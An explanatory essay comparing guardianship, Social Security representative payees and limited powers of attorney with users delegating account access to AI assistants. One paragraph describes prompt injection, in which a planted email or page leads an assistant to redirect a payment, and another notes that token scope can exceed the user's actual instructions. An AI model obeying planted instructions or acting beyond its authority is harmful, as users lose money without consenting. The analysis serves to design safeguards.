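# Limited delegation of personal authority to AI assistants: lessons from guardianship law

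## Acting for another person, and acting through software

Delegating personal authority means letting someone else handle one's money, correspondence or other affairs. People do it for convenience, as when an accountant files their tax return, or out of need, when age, illness or disability leaves them unable to do the work themselves. The arrangements range from an informal favour between neighbours to guardianship, in which a court transfers some or all of a person's decisions to someone else. Intermediate arrangements hand over one part of a person's affairs, or only provide help, and leave the person in charge of the rest.

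AI assistants, which are programs built on language models, now read their users' email, shop in their names and move money from their bank accounts. A user who lets an assistant do these things is delegating authority, and faces problems that judges, lawyers and benefit officials have handled for decades in the affairs of elderly and disabled people. The comparison is far from perfect, but the older arrangements have written rules and some record of how those rules have worked.

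### A neighbour and a cheque

Suppose Ruth has broken her ankle and asks her neighbour Tom to collect a cheque from her insurer's office in town and pay it into her bank account. Tom agrees. Ruth is now a principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and Tom is her agent. American lawyers take these terms largely from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency, without reference to payment, as arising when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents.

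Tom's actual authority is what Ruth has in fact permitted. He has authority to do something if, at the time, he reasonably believes from what Ruth has told or shown him that she wants him to do it. She never mentioned signing a receipt, but he may sign one if the office will not release the cheque otherwise. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a harder case. An employer tells a secretary to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the secretary can ask anything. The secretary pays $150 for a courier when the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the secretary probably had authority to do this, given the hurry and the lack of any other instruction. Most instructions have similar gaps, which the agent has to fill at the time.

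An agent has apparent authority to do something if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is permitted to do it. Suppose Ruth had also phoned the insurer and told the clerk that Tom deals with all her insurance. The clerk gives Tom a form that closes her claim for less than it is worth, and he signs it, though Ruth never allowed him to. The signature can still bind her because her phone call led the clerk to believe Tom had permission. Tom's word alone would not have been enough. The rule protects outsiders who cannot see what the principal and agent agreed in private. Without it, as Desai and Riedl point out, principals could keep the profitable bargains and disown the bad ones.

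The two kinds of authority also end at different times. If Ruth changes her mind and phones Tom, his actual authority ends when he gets the message. His apparent authority lasts until the clerk can no longer reasonably believe he is authorized, so Ruth should phone the office too.

Tom also owes Ruth a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for her benefit. He may not borrow the money for a week before depositing it, or accept a present from the insurer for settling the claim cheaply. He has to stay within his actual authority, keep her money separate from his, and be ready to give an accounting, a report of what he received and spent on her behalf. Ruth can consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal, but her consent counts only if Tom has dealt fairly with her and told her the facts that would affect her judgement.

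All of this assumes that Ruth has capacity, the legal ability to make a given decision for herself. She can act through Tom only where she could have acted in person. Capacity is a legal conclusion that draws on a medical one. Frolik (2007), in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, stresses that different acts require different levels of capacity. Ruth might be able to send a neighbour to the bank but unable to judge the sale of her house.

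If she has a severe stroke, Tom's authority lapses once he knows that her loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found her incapable. *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* (Boxx, 2001) explains the reasoning behind this old rule. The principal directs the agent and can dismiss him at any time, but an incapacitated principal can do neither. The rule was awkward because it ended the arrangement just when many people came to need it.

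### Guardianship and the ways around it

Until the later twentieth century, families in that position had few good options. Trusts suited people with substantial assets, and joint bank accounts covered only the money in them. For everything else, families had guardianship. Typically, a parent, an adult child or a social worker petitions a state court, and the judge asks whether the person has a disabling condition and whether it leaves them unable to manage money or personal affairs. Ruth could dismiss Tom with a phone call, but a guardian's power comes from the court, so only a judge can end or change the guardianship.

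A full, or "plenary", guardianship covers both property and personal life. *Beyond Guardianship*, a survey of state law by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, describes the rights a person can lose. Some, such as the rights to marry, vote, drive and take a job, disappear altogether because nobody else may exercise them. Many others pass to the guardian, including the power to sign contracts, spend money, consent to medical treatment, and choose the person's home or even friends. In many states the guardian needs a further court order for the gravest steps, such as committing the person to an institution or filing for divorce. The Council estimates that about 1.3 million Americans are under guardianship. Congressman Claude Pepper called guardianship "the most punitive civil penalty" an American could face short of execution, a line a Council official quoted in the press notice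 *NCD report examines civil death of the rights of people with disabilities* (2018).

Guardians often see this differently. One lawyer at a public guardian's office asked the Council's interviewers what happens when someone who reads at a second-grade level signs a contract to buy a car or sell a house. The concern is fair, because a guardianship that removes the power to contract does protect against losses from such deals, while less restrictive arrangements mostly leave the person free to sign.

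Two complaints pushed lawmakers towards narrower tools, and one was practical. Boxx describes guardianship as cumbersome, intrusive and expensive, and a 1963 study by the National Council on the Aging found that old people had varying degrees of trouble with money while the legal remedies were all or nothing. Virginia had already passed a statute in 1954 that let a principal specify in writing that her agent's power would continue if she became incapacitated. By 1983 every state had a similar statute.

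The other complaint was about liberty. *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* (Kohn and English, 2022) traces it to a 1966 case in which a federal appeals court applied the "least restrictive alternative" doctrine to confinement in mental hospitals. Under that doctrine, the state should take away no more freedom than its purpose requires. Reformers argued that guardianship involved a similar loss of rights. In a limited guardianship, the guardian receives only some of the available powers. Idaho appears to have passed the first limited guardianship statute in 1976, and by 1987 more than forty states had one. A critical series by the Associated Press led to a national reform conference in 1988. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, approved an act that forbids courts to appoint any guardian when less restrictive help would meet the person's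 needs. The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) lists supported decision-making and technological assistance as examples of such help.

Practice has lagged far behind. A 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties found that limited guardianships made up 1% of adult guardianship cases. In the District of Columbia, at least 84% of the guardianships that courts granted for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities from 2015 to 2017 were full and permanent. This evidence is thin, since few states can even count their guardianships, but both figures suggest that limited guardianships are uncommon. Kohn and English blame this partly on paperwork, because in most states a petitioner can get full powers with a single request but has to list each power when asking for limited ones. The 2017 act reverses this by requiring petitioners who want full powers to explain why limited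 powers would not be enough. Kohn and English helped draft that act, so they are not neutral about it, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

Three arrangements avoid guardianship altogether.

A representative payee is a person or organisation that the US Social Security Administration appoints to receive someone's benefits and spend them for that person. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a Social Security representative payee?*, the appointment gives the payee no power over the beneficiary's other money or property.

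A limited power of attorney is a document in which a principal gives an agent authority over named matters only, such as one bank account or the sale of a car. The principal can still act for herself, and she can revoke the power of attorney while she has capacity. No court supervises it automatically (Godfrey, 2018, *Overview of Guardianship and Alternatives to Guardianship*).

In supported decision-making, chosen supporters help a person who keeps the right to decide. Special Olympics describes its use in health care, where people with intellectual disabilities make their own decisions about treatment with help from people they trust.

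Anyone comparing these arrangements with each other or with an AI assistant needs to ask what limits the authority, who monitors its use, and who repairs the damage after a mistake or theft. With the cheque, Ruth's instructions set the limits, Ruth glances at her bank statement, and Tom repays any loss if he has the money. With a guardianship, the court's order sets the limits, and the court receives the guardian's reports and can remove and replace a guardian who breaches the duty.

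### How an AI assistant reaches an account

Software companies call many of these products "AI agents", which is unfortunate, because in law an agent is a person or an organisation. The company that builds or runs an assistant is its provider. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with added resources for planning, memory and tool use.

When a user asks an AI assistant to pay the electricity bill, the provider's software passes the request to the model with a list of tools, which are ordinary programs that can, for example, search a mailbox or submit a payment. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a search for the latest bill. The tool runs the search, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The model then names the next tool, and this repeats until the bill is paid or the model produces a question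 for the user. The model has no direct contact with the bank, because other software carries out the requests it generates.

The bank will want proof that the request comes from its customer. Often this is an access token, a digital credential that lets software use an account without the user's password. The user signs in on the bank's or email company's own page, sees the permissions the software is requesting, and approves them. The company then issues the token. Each token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. With a read-only token, a tool can open the user's messages, but the email company's server will block it from sending any. The user can cancel the token later without changing her password.

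A saved login is a cruder way to give an assistant access, because the assistant can reach more or less everything the user can unless the provider or the website adds its own checks. The assistant works in a browser where the user has already signed in, typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person would. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early example.

A token's scope can be much broader than the assistant's actual authority, because scope determines what the software is able to do, and the user may have permitted far less. Ruth might ask an assistant to draft one reply to her insurer after approving a token that allows it to send any message to anyone. This is like giving Tom all her keys so that he can fetch one envelope. A company receiving a message from the assistant sees a valid credential but doesn't know her instructions, so it is in roughly the same position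 as the insurer's clerk.

Prompt injection widens the gap. It is text planted in a page or message that an AI assistant mistakes for its user's instructions. The mistake can happen because the user's request reaches the model as text, and so does any email or web page that a tool opens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but the training does not always work. If a stranger slipped a note into the insurer's envelope telling Tom that Ruth now wanted the money in a different account, Tom would probably ring her. An assistant may proceed without checking, and the token will not stop it if the payment falls within scope. The planted note gives no one actual authority, because it does not come from Ruth.

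### Why the duty must fall on a person or a company

Nobody in the electricity example has the role Tom had. Under a Restatement comment that Kolt quotes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, gives the same rule and applies it even to a machine that serves as a go-between. Courts often follow a Restatement but are not bound by it. Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for a different rule as the technology changes. Scholars disagree about whether the rule should change.

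There are practical reasons for the rule. Agency requires consent from both sides, and Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot consent. They also observe that the law controls agents largely through the prospect of penalties, which do not deter a program. Nobody can sue or jail software, and it cannot own property, so it has no means of repaying a victim. If the duty of loyalty rested on the program alone, Ruth would have no one to claim against, so the duty has to rest on a person or a company.

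In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline suggested to a civil tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024. That case concerned a company's own chatbot dealing with the public, so it is less help when the customer's assistant makes the mistake. The loss could then plausibly fall on the user, the assistant's provider, or the bank or shop that accepted the instruction.

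AI assistants also differ from the older arrangements in that most of their users have full capacity and delegate for convenience. These users can give instructions, read a statement and cancel a token, so safeguards designed for a principal who can do none of these things would often be needless and sometimes insulting. But people who delegate to save time will not want to check every step, and some may supervise no more than a principal who lacks capacity could. A few will lose capacity while the software is still running. Tom's authority would end once he learned that Ruth's incapacity was permanent, but an ordinary access token would keep working until it expired or someone cancelled it.

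## Representative payees: authority over one stream of money

Suppose Ruth has had the stroke and cannot manage money, and her main income is a monthly Social Security payment. To go on collecting it for her, Tom would have to apply to the Social Security Administration, which might appoint him, Ruth's daughter or a local charity as her representative payee. The agency appoints payees for both Social Security, which pays retired and disabled workers and their families, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays old, blind and disabled people who have very little money.

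Representative payment is much more common than guardianship. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025) reports that about 5.7 million payees handled $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in the 2024 fiscal year. Just over half were children. The other roughly 3.8 million were adults, nearly three times the estimated number of Americans under guardianship. Relatives served more than 85% of beneficiaries. Organisations made up less than 1% of payees but served about 10% of beneficiaries.

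### Deciding that someone needs a payee

The agency presumes that an adult can manage her own benefits until it has information suggesting otherwise. It appoints a payee for anyone a court has found legally incompetent and for almost every child. In other cases, under the regulations in the eCFR's *Representative Payment*, staff consider medical evidence, such as a report from a doctor who has recently examined the beneficiary, and what relatives and friends have seen. An adult can be assigned a payee without being legally incompetent, so Ruth could lose control of her benefits but keep the right to sign contracts, sell her car and run the rest of her affairs. No judge would be involved unless she took an appeal all the way to court.

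The Social Security Advisory Board's *Improving Social Security's Representative Payee Program* (2018) points out that the finding is all or nothing. The agency has no intermediate category for someone who pays her rent reliably but would give away a lump sum. Ordinary benefit-office staff make the decision, with only a few hours of training in it. In a 2017 letter to Congress that the Board quotes, the agency conceded that its employees are not trained auditors or social workers.

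The procedure around the finding is more careful. According to the Social Security Administration's *FAQs for Beneficiaries Who Have a Representative Payee*, the agency keeps paying the beneficiary directly while it investigates. Before appointing a payee, it sends her a plain-language notice that names the proposed payee and explains that she can see the evidence and appeal both the finding and the choice of payee. If the notice came by mail and she objects within ten days, the agency rules on her objection before appointing anyone.

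The agency may withhold a beneficiary's money while it looks for a payee, but only if paying her directly is likely to cause her serious physical or mental injury, and usually for no more than a month. If the only risk is that she might spend unwisely, the agency keeps paying her during the search. Once a payee is in place, the presumption no longer helps her. To regain control, she has to show with a doctor's statement, a court order or other evidence that she can manage her benefits.

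### Choosing the payee

While she is still well, Ruth can use advance designation to name up to three people, but not organisations, whom she would want as her payee if she needed one. She gives the agency their names and telephone numbers in order of preference, and she can change or withdraw the list while she remains capable. The agency has to consider these people before anyone else, though it can pass over someone who is unwilling, barred or otherwise unsuitable. Like a durable power of attorney, advance designation helps only people who plan ahead, because they cannot make one after the agency has information that they are incapable.

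If Ruth left no list, the agency would look first to a guardian, spouse or other relative who has custody of her or shows strong concern for her, then to friends, then to institutions. It reverses this order for disabled people with a drug or alcohol addiction, because it thinks organisations may know of other help and be harder to intimidate. The Board saw no way to tell whether organisations suit these beneficiaries better.

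The agency investigates every applicant. Under the U.S. Code, *Evidence, procedure, and certification for payments*, the investigation includes a face-to-face interview where practicable, proof of identity, and a check on whether the agency has previously removed the applicant for misusing someone's benefits. The agency also runs a criminal background check on individuals and repeats it at least every five years.

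A felony conviction for any of twelve kinds of crime, including robbery, forgery, identity theft, and abuse or neglect, normally disqualifies an applicant. Custodial parents, custodial spouses and some other close family members are exempt from this automatic bar, and the agency weighs their criminal history case by case. A separate rule bars anyone who was imprisoned for more than a year after a conviction for any offence, unless the agency finds that the applicant poses no risk and the appointment is in the beneficiary's best interest. People who have a payee themselves also cannot serve.

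Creditors are a harder case because the person best placed to help is sometimes owed money. The general rule excludes anyone who sells the beneficiary goods or services, with exceptions for relatives in the same household, legal guardians, licensed care homes and a few others. The regulations give the example of two landlords. The first has helped her lodger with his bills for years, charges a reasonable rent and is the only candidate, so she may serve. The agency would reject the second, who wants only to be sure of her rent and would give the lodger whatever was left. The two differ mostly in motive, which an interviewer has to judge from a conversation. Most payees then start without any training or accreditation.

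### What the money is for

A payee has authority only over the benefits. Tom could not manage Ruth's private pension or her wages. He also could not sign a lease for her, because the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees* bars payees from signing any legal document except Social Security's own.

The agency limits what a payee may spend the benefits on. The payee has to cover current needs first, meaning food, shelter, clothing, medical care and personal comfort items, and then needs he can reasonably foresee. He saves the rest, and old debts come last. In one example from the regulations, a disabled beneficiary receives $208 a month, and the brother who acts as payee has saved $27 of it. A doctor then sends a bill for $175 for treatment given before the brother became payee. The brother may leave the bill unpaid because living costs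 take about $180 a month and the beneficiary will soon need shoes and a coat.

These rules leave the payee a good deal of discretion and the beneficiary some. Once Ruth's needs are met, she has a right to some spending money even if Tom dislikes what she buys with it. If Ruth had a drinking or drug problem, the agency would suggest that Tom buy her food and give her very little cash.

The limit on which money Tom controls is much harder to break than the limit on how he spends it. He cannot spend Ruth's pension because it never reaches him. Nothing in the payment system stops him from spending her benefits on a television for himself, so the limit on spending depends on his honesty and on somebody checking afterwards.

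A payee who saves too much of an SSI recipient's money can make the recipient ineligible for benefits, because countable resources may not exceed $2,000 for an individual or $3,000 for a couple. After a large back payment, the payee has nine months to bring the total within the limit.

### Keeping the money separate

Tom must keep Ruth's benefits apart from his own money, in an account whose title shows that the money is hers, such as "Ruth Hall by Tom Price, representative payee". Any interest is also hers. A bank clerk who sees that title knows Tom holds the money for someone else, which makes it harder for Tom to treat the account as his own. Spouses, and parents who live with the beneficiary, do not have to keep the money separate, presumably because few households could.

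Congress placed tighter limits on payees for some children. A disabled child whose SSI claim takes a long time to succeed may be owed many months of benefits at once. The agency pays certain large sums covering more than six months directly into a "dedicated account", which the payee opens only for that purpose. The payee may spend the money on medical treatment, education and job training, and on things such as therapy, special equipment or changes to the home if they relate to the child's impairment. Any other spending must relate to the impairment and have the agency's approval. Ordinary food and rent do not qualify, although the agency may allow spending that prevents malnourishment or homelessness.

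The payee has to keep receipts for this account. If he knowingly spends from it on something outside the list, he must repay the agency the full amount from his own money, apparently even when the child benefited. The restrictions still apply after the child turns eighteen or gets a new payee, until the money runs out or the child's eligibility ends. These restrictions are the closest the payee rules come to a token scope, since they attach to the account itself, but a bank will still honour a withdrawal for something outside the list.

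### Why a power of attorney is not enough

Even if Ruth signed a durable power of attorney naming her daughter years ago, the daughter still has to apply to be her payee. The Treasury rule, which FindLaw reproduces, accepts a general power of attorney for cashing tax refunds and payments for goods and services, but not for recurring benefits. Those require a special power of attorney that names the holder, describes what the cheques are for, and states that it does not transfer the right to the payments. Even a durable version lasts only six months after the beneficiary is found incompetent.

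The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) quotes two reasons the Treasury gave in 2004 for preferring a special power of attorney to a general one: a general power is easier to abuse, and a special one makes clear to everyone that the holder has not acquired the right to be paid. The Social Security Act generally forbids acquiring that right, which is called assignment. Without the prohibition, a lender could take somebody's future benefits to settle a debt. The Social Security Administration's *Power of Attorney* (1998), part of its staff manual, warns employees against sending payments to someone who merely holds a power of attorney, because this could facilitate a disguised assignment.

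Ruth cannot get this protection just because she wants a payee. The agency must first find her incapable. Many families seem to manage without a payee. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2016 study in which only about 9% of retirees aged 70 or over with dementia had one. The figure does not show how the rest handled their benefits, but some presumably relied on help that the agency had never vetted.

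### Checking on payees

Monitoring starts with an accounting, which most payees outside the beneficiary's immediate family must file at least once a year. The requirement grew out of a class action, Jordan v. Bowen, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Form SSA-624-F5*. The agency can ask where the beneficiary lived, who decided how to use the money, what it was spent on, and how much the payee saved. Payees answer from their own records, which agency staff can demand to see.

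If a payee ignores two requests to report, or gives answers that staff cannot accept or resolve, they interview him face to face and speak to the beneficiary. They may then give him guidance, require a correction, or remove him. The agency can also make a payee who fails to report collect the benefits in person at a local office.

The Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries Act of 2018 ended the annual reporting requirement for spouses, for parents who live with a minor child or a disabled adult child, and for legal guardians who live with a minor. They still have to keep records. In 2016, according to the Board, parents were the payees for 63.5% of beneficiaries, so the exemption probably covers more than half of all cases. A sensible argument for it is that a mother who buys groceries for the whole family can't easily say which of them her son's benefits paid for. But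 the agency now gets less information from exempt payees than from others, even though it relies on them most.

The same Act requires the agency to give state protection and advocacy bodies at least $25 million a year to review payees, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2024). These federally funded organisations, one in each state, defend the rights of people with disabilities. Their reviewers interview payees and beneficiaries, visit homes and go through financial records. They check that the beneficiary has no unmet needs and that the payee has accounted for all the money and saved the surplus properly. If something is wrong, they can draw up a plan to correct it.

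The Social Security Administration must visit individual payees who serve 15 or more beneficiaries, certified community nonprofits, other agencies that serve 50 or more, and any payee who charges a fee, generally every three or four years. It must choose which other payees to visit based on the risk of misuse, and relatives who live with the beneficiary are not exempt. To choose among payees with few beneficiaries, it uses a predictive statistical model. The US Government Accountability Office analysed this model in a review of organisational payees.

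### When a payee takes the money

Under the U.S. Code, a payee misuses benefits when he converts them to something other than the beneficiary's use and benefit. Once the agency or a court finds misuse, the agency must promptly stop sending him payments. It can also remove him for lesser failings, such as refusing to produce an accounting. He must repay whatever he took, and the agency can pursue the debt as if it had overpaid him benefits of his own. A court can fine or imprison him if he is convicted. He can serve again only by exception, and the agency must then evaluate his performance at least every three months until it is satisfied that he poses no risk.

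Whether a beneficiary gets stolen money back depends on what kind of payee took it. Suppose a payee takes $4,000 of Ruth's benefits. If the payee is an organisation, or an individual who serves 15 or more beneficiaries, the agency must replace the $4,000 even if it recovers nothing from the payee. If the payee is Tom, who serves only Ruth, the agency must replace the money only if its own negligence in investigating or monitoring him led to the loss. Otherwise Ruth gets whatever the agency can recover from Tom.

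The regulations define negligence fairly broadly, to include failing to follow the agency's own procedures, being slow to investigate a report of misuse, and failing to stop payments after a finding of misuse. If Ruth's daughter reported Tom in March and nobody investigated until June, Ruth would have a good claim to the money he took in between. But somebody has to notice the misuse and report it first. Most beneficiaries have a relative as payee, and nearly all of those relatives must fall below the threshold of 15, so the automatic guarantee doesn't apply, and often no annual report is required either.

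A nonprofit payee that charges a fee must, unlike Tom, carry a bond or insurance so that money stolen by its staff can be repaid. The cover must at least equal an average month's benefits plus everything the nonprofit has saved for its beneficiaries. For example, a nonprofit that receives $12,000 a month and holds $5,000 in savings needs at least $17,000 of cover.

The definition of misuse also fits theft better than error. If Tom tried to pay Ruth's gas bill and a fraudster tricked him into sending the money elsewhere, it isn't obvious that he converted anything. The agency might remove him as payee for poor management, but it would have to replace the money only if it classed the payment as misuse.

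### The kind of payee these rules expect

The safeguards depend on the agency being able to identify the payee. An interviewer can ask a landlord why she wants to be a payee, and a background check follows one person's record from year to year. An organisation has an employer number and officers who answer for it. Software has no criminal record or motives to examine, and a provider can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the product's name.

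The rules for payees also assume that the payee has something to lose. Tom could lose his savings, reputation and liberty, but Ruth may still recover little if he has already spent the money he took. With an AI assistant, the party with something to lose would have to be a company such as the provider, which could repay Ruth or buy a bond.

The least visible assumption is that money moves slowly. Annual reports and visits every few years make some sense when a payee receives one deposit a month and pays a handful of bills from it. Monthly deposits also limit what a thief can take at once to that month's benefit and any savings. An AI assistant with access to the same account could make a year's worth of payments in an afternoon, and the first annual report might not be due until eleven months later.

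## Limited powers of attorney: authority listed in a document

Ruth herself grants the authority in a limited power of attorney, whereas a payee's authority comes from the Social Security Administration. She therefore has to sign the document while she still has capacity, and she can make it as narrow as she likes. She might let Tom pay household bills from one bank account, up to $500 a bill, until the end of December, which limits him by subject, amount and date. Or she might limit him to a single transaction, such as selling her car for at least $6,000.

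The main American model for these documents is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission. In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (2013), Linda Whitton, a law professor who served as the Act's lead drafter, counted 14 jurisdictions that had adopted it, and more have followed. States often change the wording when they adopt it, and the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* departs from the model on some important points.

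Most of the Act consists of defaults, which apply unless the document provides otherwise. By default, Ruth's power of attorney takes effect when she signs it, continues if she loses capacity, and does not expire through the passage of time. Tom's power to sell the car ends when he sells it, because that accomplishes its purpose. But if Ruth leaves out the December end date, his power over her bills could still be valid ten years later.

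The Act also lets a principal grant authority by naming a common subject, which can give the agent more power than the principal intended. If Ruth's document gives Tom authority over "banks and other financial institutions", he gets every power in section 208. The South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a 2016 bill that closely follows the uniform wording, lists eleven powers in that section. Tom could close Ruth's accounts, borrow money in her name, pledge her belongings as security and empty her safe deposit box, even though she only wanted him to pay the gas bill. Section 203 adds incidental powers, such as reading messages meant for her and hiring a lawyer. If two of the listed subjects overlap, the broader authority controls.

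Ruth can strike out any of this, but only if she knows it is there. Whitton doubts that most people do. The provisions on authority fill nine pages of the published uniform laws, and few principals or agents will read them. Whitton recommends that lawyers write a separate explanation of what the agent may do, which the principal can check and the agent can keep. A user who approves an access token with a broad scope can also grant authority without knowing what it includes.

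### Two forms with limits built in

Many US brokerages offer a form, usually called a limited trading authorisation, that lets someone else place trades in a customer's account but not withdraw money from it. The Act similarly separates buying and selling shares, which section 206 covers, from bank withdrawals, which section 208 covers. The brokerage form is narrower than section 206, which also allows an agent to close the account or borrow against the shares.

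The brokerage can enforce this limit itself. It will carry out Tom's order to sell Ruth's shares and refuse his request to send him the proceeds. That blocks the simplest kind of theft, but Tom could still lose most of her savings on bad trades, or use her money to buy shares that he is secretly selling at an inflated price.

Form 2848 lets a taxpayer appoint someone to deal with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The taxpayer lists the type of tax, the tax form and the years concerned. For those matters, the representative can see confidential tax information and sign agreements and waivers. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* forbid the representative to cash a refund cheque or direct a payment into an account they control. According to the IRS's *Power of Attorney and Declaration of Representative*, the representative can sign the tax return only in limited situations,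 and the taxpayer has to grant that power separately.

The form also restricts who can be a representative. TaxAct's *Form 2848*, a help page for its tax software, explains that a taxpayer may name only individuals, and only those eligible to practise before the IRS. Most are lawyers, accountants or licensed tax advisers, though close relatives can serve in some cases.

Filers can use line 5b of Form 2848 to rule out particular acts. But the IRS's *Items to consider while completing Form 2848* classes entries there as modifications and tells filers to avoid them to prevent problems. Personal limits presumably fit badly into a system built to process standard ones. Even among standard forms, the IRS sends many back because someone filled them in or filed them incorrectly, according to The Tax Adviser's *Power of attorney and declaration of representative*.

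The IRS normally records these authorisations in a central file, so an employee can look up a representative's authority before discussing a case. The brokerage also keeps its own form on record. Both institutions designed the limits they must respect. By contrast, when Tom takes a document written by Ruth's lawyer to a bank, the clerk has to work out what it permits.

### Powers that need their own line

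Under the Act, some powers are dangerous enough that general wording never grants them, even in a document that lets Tom do everything Ruth could do. Section 201 lists eight of these express-grant powers. An agent needs specific permission to make gifts, to create or change a trust, to change who inherits a joint account, or to change the beneficiary of something like a life insurance policy. The agent also needs specific permission to hand the agent's own authority to someone else, to give up the principal's right to a survivor's pension, to refuse property on her behalf, or to use powers she holds as a fiduciary for other people.

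States had disagreed about gifts. Some treated a general power as including them, because gifts made before the principal dies can reduce the tax on her estate. Others excluded them to protect incapacitated people from agents who might give themselves the principal's money. The Act excludes gifts by default, but a principal who wants them for tax planning can expressly authorize them in the document.

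If Ruth does grant a power to make gifts, section 217 limits it by default. Tom may give each recipient no more in a year than the federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. Each gift must also fit what he knows of Ruth's aims or, if he doesn't know them, her best interest. An agent could still give five people a total of $95,000 a year.

Another default rule bars an agent from using these powers to benefit himself or anyone he has a legal duty to support, unless the document allows it. The rule applies to Tom, who is a neighbour, but not to an agent who is the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant. This exemption makes it easy for a husband to continue the family's usual Christmas gifts. But it also removes a safeguard against close relatives, who pose much of the risk, because most people who financially exploit an older person are close to the victim, usually relatives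 or caregivers.

These limits mainly affect the drafting of the document, when they make Ruth and her lawyer think about gifts before she signs. A bank clerk can't tell from the payment alone that a transfer to Tom's nephew is a gift and a transfer to a roofer is not.

### Duties the principal can and cannot waive

Section 114 imposes three duties that the document cannot remove. Tom must do what he knows Ruth reasonably expects or, if he does not know, what is in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she granted.

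Good faith requires little of an agent. The Act defines it as "honesty in fact", and Whitton stresses that it does not require competence. An honest agent who carelessly loses half of Ruth's savings has still met this duty.

He has probably breached a default duty, though. An agent must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgement, take ordinary care, and keep records of what he receives and spends. He must also cooperate with whoever makes Ruth's health care decisions, and try to preserve her plans for who inherits what, as far as he knows them and they still suit her interests. Ruth can waive any of these duties in the document.

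Ruth can also excuse Tom in advance from liability for breaching his duties. Under section 115, a clause excusing him has no effect if he acted dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference, or if he abused her trust to get it into the document. Such a clause can be reasonable, for example if Ruth's children are likely to sue whoever manages her money and no sensible person might agree to do it without some protection.

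The Act also allows more conflicts of interest than the older law of agency, which required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Ruth's daughter may expect to inherit the house she is paying to repair, which would have been awkward under the old rule. Under the Act, an agent who acts carefully and in Ruth's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) reports a national survey in which 84% of the lawyers who responded wanted this stated explicitly in the law.

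The duty to follow Ruth's expectations is the hardest to apply. Whitton gives the example of Douglas, who names his wife as agent and his eldest son as her successor. His wife has made financial decisions with him for years and knows why they gave one child a house deposit and paid another's legal bills. The son knows none of this, because his parents kept it private. Writing everything down would help him but could restrict his mother when circumstances change.

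Whitton suggests that an agent in the son's position follow an order of questions from her work on guardianship. He should first look for anything his father asked for, then infer his father's wishes from his past statements, choices and values. If he finds no guidance there, he should decide what is best for his father, drawing on what professionals and people close to his father say. He may also consider the effects on others that a reasonable person would consider.

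### More than one agent

Naming a second agent can add risk, because section 111 lets each co-agent act alone unless the document requires them to agree. If Ruth names both Tom and her daughter without that requirement, either could empty an account without telling the other. The drafters chose this default partly because banks hesitate to deal with one of several agents, but their comments discourage naming co-agents at all. A principal who can still supervise her agents has two people to watch, and if she loses capacity, they may fight for control of her money.

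Requiring both agents to sign would let each check the other, but it would cause delay and perhaps deadlock. An Iowa committee that marked up the Act in 2008 preferred majority decisions. The Act's drafters recommend naming one agent and a successor instead.

Co-agents have no duty to monitor each other. But if Tom actually knows that Ruth's daughter is stealing or about to steal, he must tell Ruth, and if Ruth is incapacitated, he must take reasonable steps to protect her. If he does nothing, he is liable for losses he could have prevented.

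### Revoking a power that others still trust

Under section 110, Tom's authority ends if Ruth revokes it or dies, if Tom dies, resigns or loses capacity, or on any end date in the document. If the agent is her husband, his authority ends by default when either spouse files for divorce. In Virginia, an agent's authority also ends when a court convicts the agent of financially exploiting the principal.

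Signing a new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless the new document says so. The drafters wanted people to be able to add a second agent for one job without dismissing the first by accident. A new Form 2848, by contrast, cancels earlier ones for the same taxes and years unless the taxpayer asks to keep them.

An agent's acts can still bind the principal after she revokes the agent's authority. Suppose Ruth has signed a notarised power that lets Tom sell her car. On Monday she tells him that she has changed her mind. On Tuesday he shows the document to Maria, who does not know about the revocation, and sells her the car for $6,500. Section 110 protects anyone who acts in good faith without actually knowing that the authority has ended, so the sale binds Ruth. She cannot take the car back from Maria, but she can claim against Tom, who must restore the value of her property to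 what it would have been without his breach. Section 110 would also protect Tom if Ruth had revoked by letter and the letter had not yet reached him.

Section 119 goes further for documents that appear to have been notarised. Someone who accepts one in good faith may treat it as genuine and in force, and the agent as acting within his authority, unless she actually knows otherwise. Maria can therefore rely on a sale at $4,000 if Ruth gave Tom the $6,000 minimum in a private note, but probably not if the minimum is in the document and Maria reads it.

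Getting the document back from Tom would give Ruth limited protection, because a photocopy generally has the same effect as the original. She would need to tell everyone he might deal with, and even that might fail at a large company. Under section 119, a business counts as knowing something only if the employee who handles the transaction knows it. If Ruth told her bank's call centre on Monday, a branch clerk who never saw the message could still honour Tom's document on Tuesday.

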